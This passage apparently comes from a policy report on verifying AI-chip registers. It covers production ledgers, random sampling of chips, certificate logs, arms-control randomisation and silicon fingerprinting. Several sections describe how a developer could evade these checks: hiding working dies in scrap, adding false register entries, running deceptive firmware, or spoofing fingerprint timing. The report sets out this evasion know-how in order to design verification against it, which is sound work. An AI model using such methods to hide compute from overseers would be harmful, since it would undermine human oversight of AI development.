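Anyone who has the master key can compute the chip's key, even though the issuer has made no mistake. The chip's key is inside a real chip, is different from every other chip's key, and looks random to anyone without the master key.

A station might need to replace only part of the seed. If the section is still unlocked after the chip has written its 512 random bits, the station could set 472 of them to 1. The other 40 would still be random, leaving about a trillion possible seeds, which is enough to give nearly every chip a different key but few enough for a computer to try them all. A careful design would prevent this by locking the section immediately or detecting the altered bits, but a verifier would have to confirm that the chip does one of these.

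The chip could state in its certificate request that it generated the secret itself, but it would have to authenticate that statement with some key. If it used the identity key, a station that had chosen the secret could compute that key and make the same statement. A second key already in the chip would help only if the station couldn't know that one either, and the verifier would then have to ask where the second key came from.

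Testing finished chips wouldn't show where their seeds came from. A laboratory that managed to read a seed out of the fuses would find 512 bits that looked random, whatever their source. A verifier could take blank chips from the production line and confirm that they could generate their own seeds, but this wouldn't show whether the station had instructed the other chips to do so.

The best protection is probably for the developer to design the chip so that only the chip's own generator can write the seed and nothing can change it afterwards. The verifier would then need to check that the manufactured chips matched that design. If the design allows a seed from outside, somebody has to check the station's program, which Clipper's officers couldn't do by standing next to the machine.

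Even a secret that the chip generates itself may not stay on the chip. People with physical access have extracted keys from chips already in use, and the developer has that access to every chip it operates. CNAS warns that commercial security hardware isn't typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

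## Whether an outsider can find false identities and unregistered chips

A retained copy of a key may leave no trace, but false identities and unregistered chips are easier to look for. A false identity has no chip of its own for the developer to show an inspector. An unregistered chip was cut from a wafer, and the foundry knows how many wafers it made. If a verifier can use these facts to catch a dishonest issuer, it matters less who the issuer is.

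### Counting chips from the wafer to the certificate

A production ledger compares the number of chips at each stage of manufacture with the number of certificates. Suppose a developer's order comes to 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each:

| Stage | Calculation | Number | Who has the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies on finished wafers | 1,000 × 60 | 60,000 | The foundry, and the design partner if it placed the order |
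| Dies that pass wafer test | 70% of 60,000 | 42,000 | Whoever runs wafer test |
| Chips that survive packaging and final test | 95% of 42,000 | 39,900 | The test contractor |
| Certificates | From the issuer's records | 39,400 | The issuer |
| Chips to explain | 39,900 − 39,400 | 500 | Nobody yet |

The 500 chips might be in a laboratory, or running in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. A contractor might not notice the gap, because the foundry doesn't see the certificates and the issuer doesn't see the wafers. The developer probably receives all these counts, so the verifier should get each count directly from the company that produced it.

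The gap in this example is too small to matter much, because 500 chips of the kind used in the earlier compute-accounting example would need over six years for a training run of 10^26 operations. But 500 is 1.25% of 39,900, and the same percentage of the 7 million chips Google reportedly targets for 2028 is about 88,000, enough to finish that run in 13 days. A verifier therefore has to set its tolerance as a number of chips rather than a percentage.

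Some of the gap usually has an innocent explanation. Engineers take early samples for their laboratories, and reliability tests destroy some chips. Chips also spend weeks between stages, so the verifier should compare counts for the same batch of wafers, not for the same month.

A developer could later report a working chip as broken, take it off the register and go on using it. To prevent this, the verifier would have to see the broken chip, or what remained of it, before closing the entry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 177 of 39,400 chips would be returned as broken each year.

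A developer that has rigged the test program can hide far more chips in scrap. In the example, 18,000 dies fail wafer test. If the true pass rate is 72% rather than 70%, 1,200 of those dies work. Even a die with real faults may be useful, because chipmakers often switch off a few bad blocks and sell the rest of the chip. Someone independent would need to count the rejects, retest some and watch the others being destroyed.

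The expected number of certificates depends on how many computing dies each package contains. If each contains two, the 42,000 good dies make 21,000 packages, of which 19,950 survive. A verifier who expected 39,900 certificates would then accuse an honest developer. But if the developer falsely claimed to use two-die packages, a verifier who accepted the claim would miss half the chips. Opening a few packages would show how many dies they contain. The verifier could also compare the number of chips with memory sales, since each package needs a fixed number of memory stacks. If each needs eight, 5,000 hidden chips would need 40,000 stacks, and the memory makers would have a record of selling them.

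The ledger depends on an accurate count of wafers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists three ways to make chips in secret: a declared factory can under-report its production, it can contain undeclared machines, or the entire factory can be undeclared. For the most advanced chips, under-reporting seems the most likely, because few companies can build a factory that makes them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that factories report their volumes and destinations to an international register, with regular and surprise audits of their records.

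The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, already requires chip fabricators to report quarterly on some of the companies whose designs they make, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Those reports are meant to establish who the customers are. A production ledger would also need wafer counts, which would come from a fabricator that depends on those customers for its income.

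### Asking registered chips to sign

A ledger can balance despite fraud, because the developer can add a false identity for each chip it leaves off the register, as in the earlier example with 20,000 of each. To find the false identities, the verifier can pick random entries from the register and ask to see each entry's chip produce a signature.

The calculation is much like the earlier one for finding altered FlexHEG processors. If a share f of the entries is false, the chance that n picks include at least one false entry is:

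- chance of catching the fraud = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of false entries | Picks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

Fleet size barely affects these numbers, so 299 picks work about as well for 7 million chips as for 40,000. Belfield argues similarly that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips. But in a fleet of 7 million, 0.1% is 7,000 chips. If two inspectors can test 20 chips a day, 299 picks take them 15 working days and 3,000 take 150. They can spread the work out, since ten rounds of 299 picks are about as good as one round of 3,000, provided the false entries stay on the register throughout.

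The formula assumes that every entry is equally likely to be selected. If inspectors save on travel by visiting only 3 of a developer's 20 sites, and all the false entries are listed under one site, they have a 15% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they test.

They also have to go in person, since a server could answer a remote challenge. A visit might go like this:

1. The inspectors name the entries only after they arrive.
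2. Staff take them to each chip and disconnect its machine from every network.
3. The inspectors connect their own reader, send a random challenge and check the signature against the public key on the register.
4. They seal or mark the chip, so that nobody can present it again under another identity.

Checking a server's serial number isn't enough to detect a fake, because someone can move the sticker from a real server to a dummy. Asking the server to sign a challenge would expose the dummy, which can't do so. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China. They allege that the men set out thousands of dummy servers to be inspected in place of machines that had already left, and that one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York,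 *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). No court has ruled on the charges.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a method that doesn't require inspectors to travel. The verifier names chips by serial number, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Meeting this short deadline is evidence that the chips were already in the country. Because serial numbers can be forged, they recommend confirming a chip's identity by powering it up and having it sign. They think removing a few chips would burden owners little, since data centres already swap out faulty ones and the government could lend replacements.

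The delay is a weakness against a developer that provisions its own chips. If the developer has kept some blank chips and a provisioning station, two days may be enough to write the secret for a false entry into one of the chips and send it off. Announcing the entry on site leaves less time for this. Even then, a genuine chip running deceptive firmware might respond using a false key loaded into its ordinary memory, so the inspectors' reader would have to start the chip with firmware they had approved.

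Inspectors will sometimes be told that a chip is away for repair. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year and each replacement takes a month, only about 0.04% are away at any time. An honest developer would then give this reason for one of the 299 picks in roughly one inspection in nine. Three or four such cases in a single inspection would be very suspicious.

Sampling can also expose a copied key if the copy is being used to hide that the original chip has been moved elsewhere, because the developer won't be able to produce that chip. It won't expose a copy if the original chip is still in its rack, since that chip will sign correctly.

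The same formula applies to scrapped dies. If 1,200 of the 18,000 rejected dies actually work, retesting 44 randomly chosen rejects gives a 95% chance of finding at least one working die. The inspectors would have to use a test program that the developer couldn't rig.

### Why inspectors also need to start from the data-centre floor

A sample drawn from the register cannot include an unregistered chip. To test whether the register is complete, inspectors have to start from the chips by choosing racks at random, having each chip sign, and looking up its public key on the register. Financial auditors also check a warehouse in both directions, from list to shelf and from shelf to list, because the list may include goods that don't exist or omit goods that are there.

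The developer in the earlier example has 50,000 registered chips and 40,000 unregistered ones. If it keeps them all in the same buildings, an inspector could test every chip on the register and find nothing wrong. But 44% of the chips in the buildings are unregistered, so testing six chosen at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one.

The checks have to cover chips in storage too. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can't answer a remote challenge until somebody has installed it and connected it to a network. Inspectors could power up a few chips from a warehouse, or seal and count the boxes.

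A floor sample of any size would miss unregistered chips that the developer keeps in a building the inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to detect, and advances in training methods may allow many small sites to work as one large one. They would therefore rather track chips from the factory, where the supply chain is narrow. The ledger complements the floor sample because it can show that chips are missing even if nobody knows where they went.

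People may know where unregistered chips went. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest checks to introduce, because they need no new technology. How well these programmes work depends on how many people take part in a fraud and how loyal they are. A programme is more likely to expose a hidden building with 40,000 chips, which needs technicians, electricians and a network team, than a few engineers with a list of false keys.

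### What certificate logs did for the web

Web browsers had to deal with dishonest or compromised issuers long before anyone proposed registering AI chips. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate for the bank's website. In 2011 browsers accepted certificates from about 600 authorities, any of which could certify any site, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

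One of them was DigiNotar, a small Dutch company. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, describes his firm Fox-IT's investigation of a break-in there. Hackers had issued at least 531 false certificates, including some for Google, Skype and the CIA. DigiNotar discovered and revoked more than 300 of them in July, but it missed one for Google that the hackers had created on 10 July. Somebody used that certificate against internet users in Iran through most of August, until Google's Chrome browser warned one of them about it. DigiNotar had received requests to check whether the certificate was still valid from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran.

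DigiNotar's own records contained no trace of that certificate. Its status service normally returned "good" for certificates it had no record of, so it returned "good" for the forged one until 29 August. Browser makers had no complete list of the false certificates, so they could only stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also broke many genuine Dutch websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

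DigiNotar kept its signing servers in a physically very secure room, and an independent auditor inspected the company every year. But the servers were accessible from its management network, and a single weak password gave access to all of them. An authority that accredits a provisioning plant once a year could miss the same kind of fault.

The web's answer was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. It works like this:

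1. The issuer sends each certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the certificate.
2. The browser rejects a certificate that comes without receipts. Chrome and Safari, which together have over 90% of the market, require receipts from more than one log, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024).
3. Website owners, or companies that work for them, download the logs and look for certificates that they didn't order.
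4. Other programs, called auditors, check that the logs have kept their promises.

The logs are structured to make changes easy to catch. A log computes a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, called the root. Changing or deleting any entry would change the root. In a log of eight entries, the log can prove that it includes a given entry by supplying three fingerprints: those of the entry's neighbour, the other pair in its half of the log, and the four entries in the other half. Anyone can combine these with the entry and check whether the result matches the root. For 7 million entries, a proof needs only 23 fingerprints.

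A dishonest log operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Observers can detect this by comparing the roots they have received, which *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) calls a gossip protocol. For AI chips, two treaty partners could exchange roots once a day. If the roots matched, both would know that the developer had given them the same register.

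A log of chip identities would therefore stop a developer or an authority from quietly adding, removing or backdating entries. It would also help an honest developer notice if a thief had used its signing key to certify chips the developer never made. But someone has to recognise that an entry is false. Google can find a forged certificate for google.com because it knows which certificates it ordered. If Google itself certified a TPU that didn't exist, no owner would complain. According to *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017), an auditor can prove conclusively that a log has deleted an entry, but nobody can prove conclusively from a log that a suspicious certificate is improper.

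A logged certificate may not be in use. The web hosting company Cloudflare orders a spare for each customer in case it has to replace the first one quickly. Similarly, an entry in a chip log could belong to a chip destroyed years ago. A log also can't reveal unregistered chips, which never received a certificate, unless someone compares it with the ledger or the chips on the floor.

Developers would dislike a public log because it would tell competitors how many chips they had. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems, notes that people have mined the web's logs for business relationships and unreleased products. There are at least two ways to prevent this:

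- The developer publishes only the root, which is the same size for ten chips as for ten million, and gives the full list to the verifier in confidence.
- The developer publishes a fingerprint of each certificate together with a secret random number, so that outsiders can't tell what it stands for. It then adds filler entries to disguise the total. The word "filler" has to be part of what it fingerprints, or it could later present those entries as real chips.

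Neither method should hide the total from the verifier, who needs it for the ledger. The developer can reasonably keep its fleet size secret from everyone else.

### How arms inspectors use random selection

Random selection also helps when each side distrusts the other's equipment. When a nuclear inspector wants to bring a radiation detector into a weapons facility, the host worries that it contains a spying device, and the inspector worries that the host will tamper with it. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who used their own equipment had to send it 30 days in advance, and the host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination. This protected the host but also gave it a chance to tamper with the equipment.

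Arms-control specialists have designed a fairer procedure. The two sides develop the detector together, and the host examines several copies. The inspector then picks one at random to use and others to take home and examine. The remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes three others home. If the host has altered two, there is a 13% chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home three clean ones, and a 53% chance that the inspector takes home at least one altered copy. Altering only one copy, or more than two, doesn't improve the host's chance of success.

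The roles can also be reversed. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the sensors and records how each one scatters laser light, to identify it later. The host then picks some sensors at random and takes them apart.

An authority could use these ideas for the sealed device it installs on the test floor. It would build ten, let the developer pick a few to dismantle, and choose at random which of the others to connect. The developer could then be fairly confident that the device wasn't stealing its secrets, and the authority would have less reason to fear a substitute.

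The two sides could also pick the chips to inspect at random, using a method that neither can control. Otherwise, a developer might suspect inspectors of choosing the racks they most want to spy on. Each side writes down a number up to 40,000, the size of the register, and gives the other a fingerprint of that number combined with some random text. They then reveal the numbers and add them, subtracting 40,000 if the total is higher. If the numbers are 31,007 and 22,450, the inspectors check the chip at entry 13,457.

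Random selection can bring an altered device to the laboratory, but the laboratory still has to find the alteration. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted inspection system for warheads, partly because it is difficult to show that electronics contain no hidden switches. They built their prototype around the 6502, an old processor with only about 4,200 transistors. An AI chip has billions, so it would be much less reassuring if a laboratory examined one and found no alteration.

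### Fingerprints of the silicon itself

A verifier who worries about copied keys might prefer to identify a chip by something nobody can copy. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to do this using small manufacturing differences between Nvidia chips. Their program makes a chip's many processor blocks race repeatedly to add 1 to a shared counter, and records the order in which they finish. Each chip produces its own pattern. The verifier supplies a random number that changes the race, so an owner can't replay an old result.

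The researchers ran the program on each of 24 H200 chips, ten times with each of two random numbers, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and number, eight runs served as the record and two as the test. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, though with so few chips the true figure could be as low as 98.5%.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measures the time each processor block takes to reach the chip's shared memory cache. Two L40 chips had almost the same average time but clearly different patterns across their blocks, and a classifier told them apart every time. The likely causes are manufacturing variation and which 2 of the 144 blocks Nvidia had switched off. A sample of two can't show how often two chips in a large fleet would look alike.

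Even a low error rate can be too high for an inspection. If a single run fails to recognise a genuine chip 1.2% of the time, 299 picks will produce three or four false alarms, about as many as the real ones from a register with 1% false entries. Repeating the test would help, but Tee and Happel say they still need to try it on more chips, at different temperatures, and after chips have aged or been transported.

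Recording the fingerprints would also take time. The verifier should use each random number only once, so 100 future checks need 100 sets of records. Each set takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds, so recording 100 sets would take nearly 39 minutes per chip. Recording seven million chips a year would require about 500 test positions running day and night.

Fingerprints suit in-person inspections better than remote location checks. An owner who could make the race finish 1% sooner would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel an extra 4,350 km each way, so the chip could be moved that much further away. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and the risk that someone could simulate a chip well enough to do without it. They add that testing for such attacks would be much easier with inside knowledge of how the chip works. For an in-house chip, the company under inspection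 has that knowledge. Neither experiment included a TPU.

If the method works at scale, it may be most useful for confirming that the chip an inspector is examining is the one that left the test floor. A blank chip given a false secret would fail that check, even though its signature was valid. But someone other than the developer would have to record the fingerprints, because the developer could record the wrong ones.

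### How the issuer affects each check

| Check | If the developer issues | If a contractor issues | If an authority issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production ledger | Strong, if the contractors report directly to the verifier | Weaker, especially if one company makes, packages and certifies the chips | Strong, with an extra count from the authority's device on the test floor |
| Sample from the register | Essential, because the developer's signature isn't independent evidence | Tests whether the contractor gave in to its customer | Tests whether somebody deceived or corrupted the authority |
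| Sample from the floor | Finds unregistered chips at known sites | The same | The same |
| Certificate log | Stops the developer from showing different registers to different verifiers | Lets the contractor's other customers see what it signs | Lets member states see what the authority signs |
| Silicon fingerprints | Little use unless somebody else records them | Useful, if the contractor runs the recording program and has checked it | Most useful, but still experimental |

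The ledger is the only check that could weaken when the developer gives up the issuer's role. If TSMC makes, packages and certifies a chip, it supplies every number in the comparison and can make them agree. The verifier would then need figures from another company, such as a memory supplier, or would need to send its own people to count wafers.

Data centres need to be inspected even if the issuer is honest. If an authority signs every certificate correctly but has no right to enter the developer's buildings, the developer could obtain 1,200 good dies from the scrap, package them elsewhere and run them without certificates. The authority's records would be accurate but wouldn't include those chips. A developer that signs its own certificates would find it harder to cheat than this if the foundry reported its wafers, inspectors watched the scrap, and the verifier could test 3,000 chips a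 year wherever it liked. Google's register for Titan would be much better evidence if outsiders could test it this way, but no developer is known to allow it.
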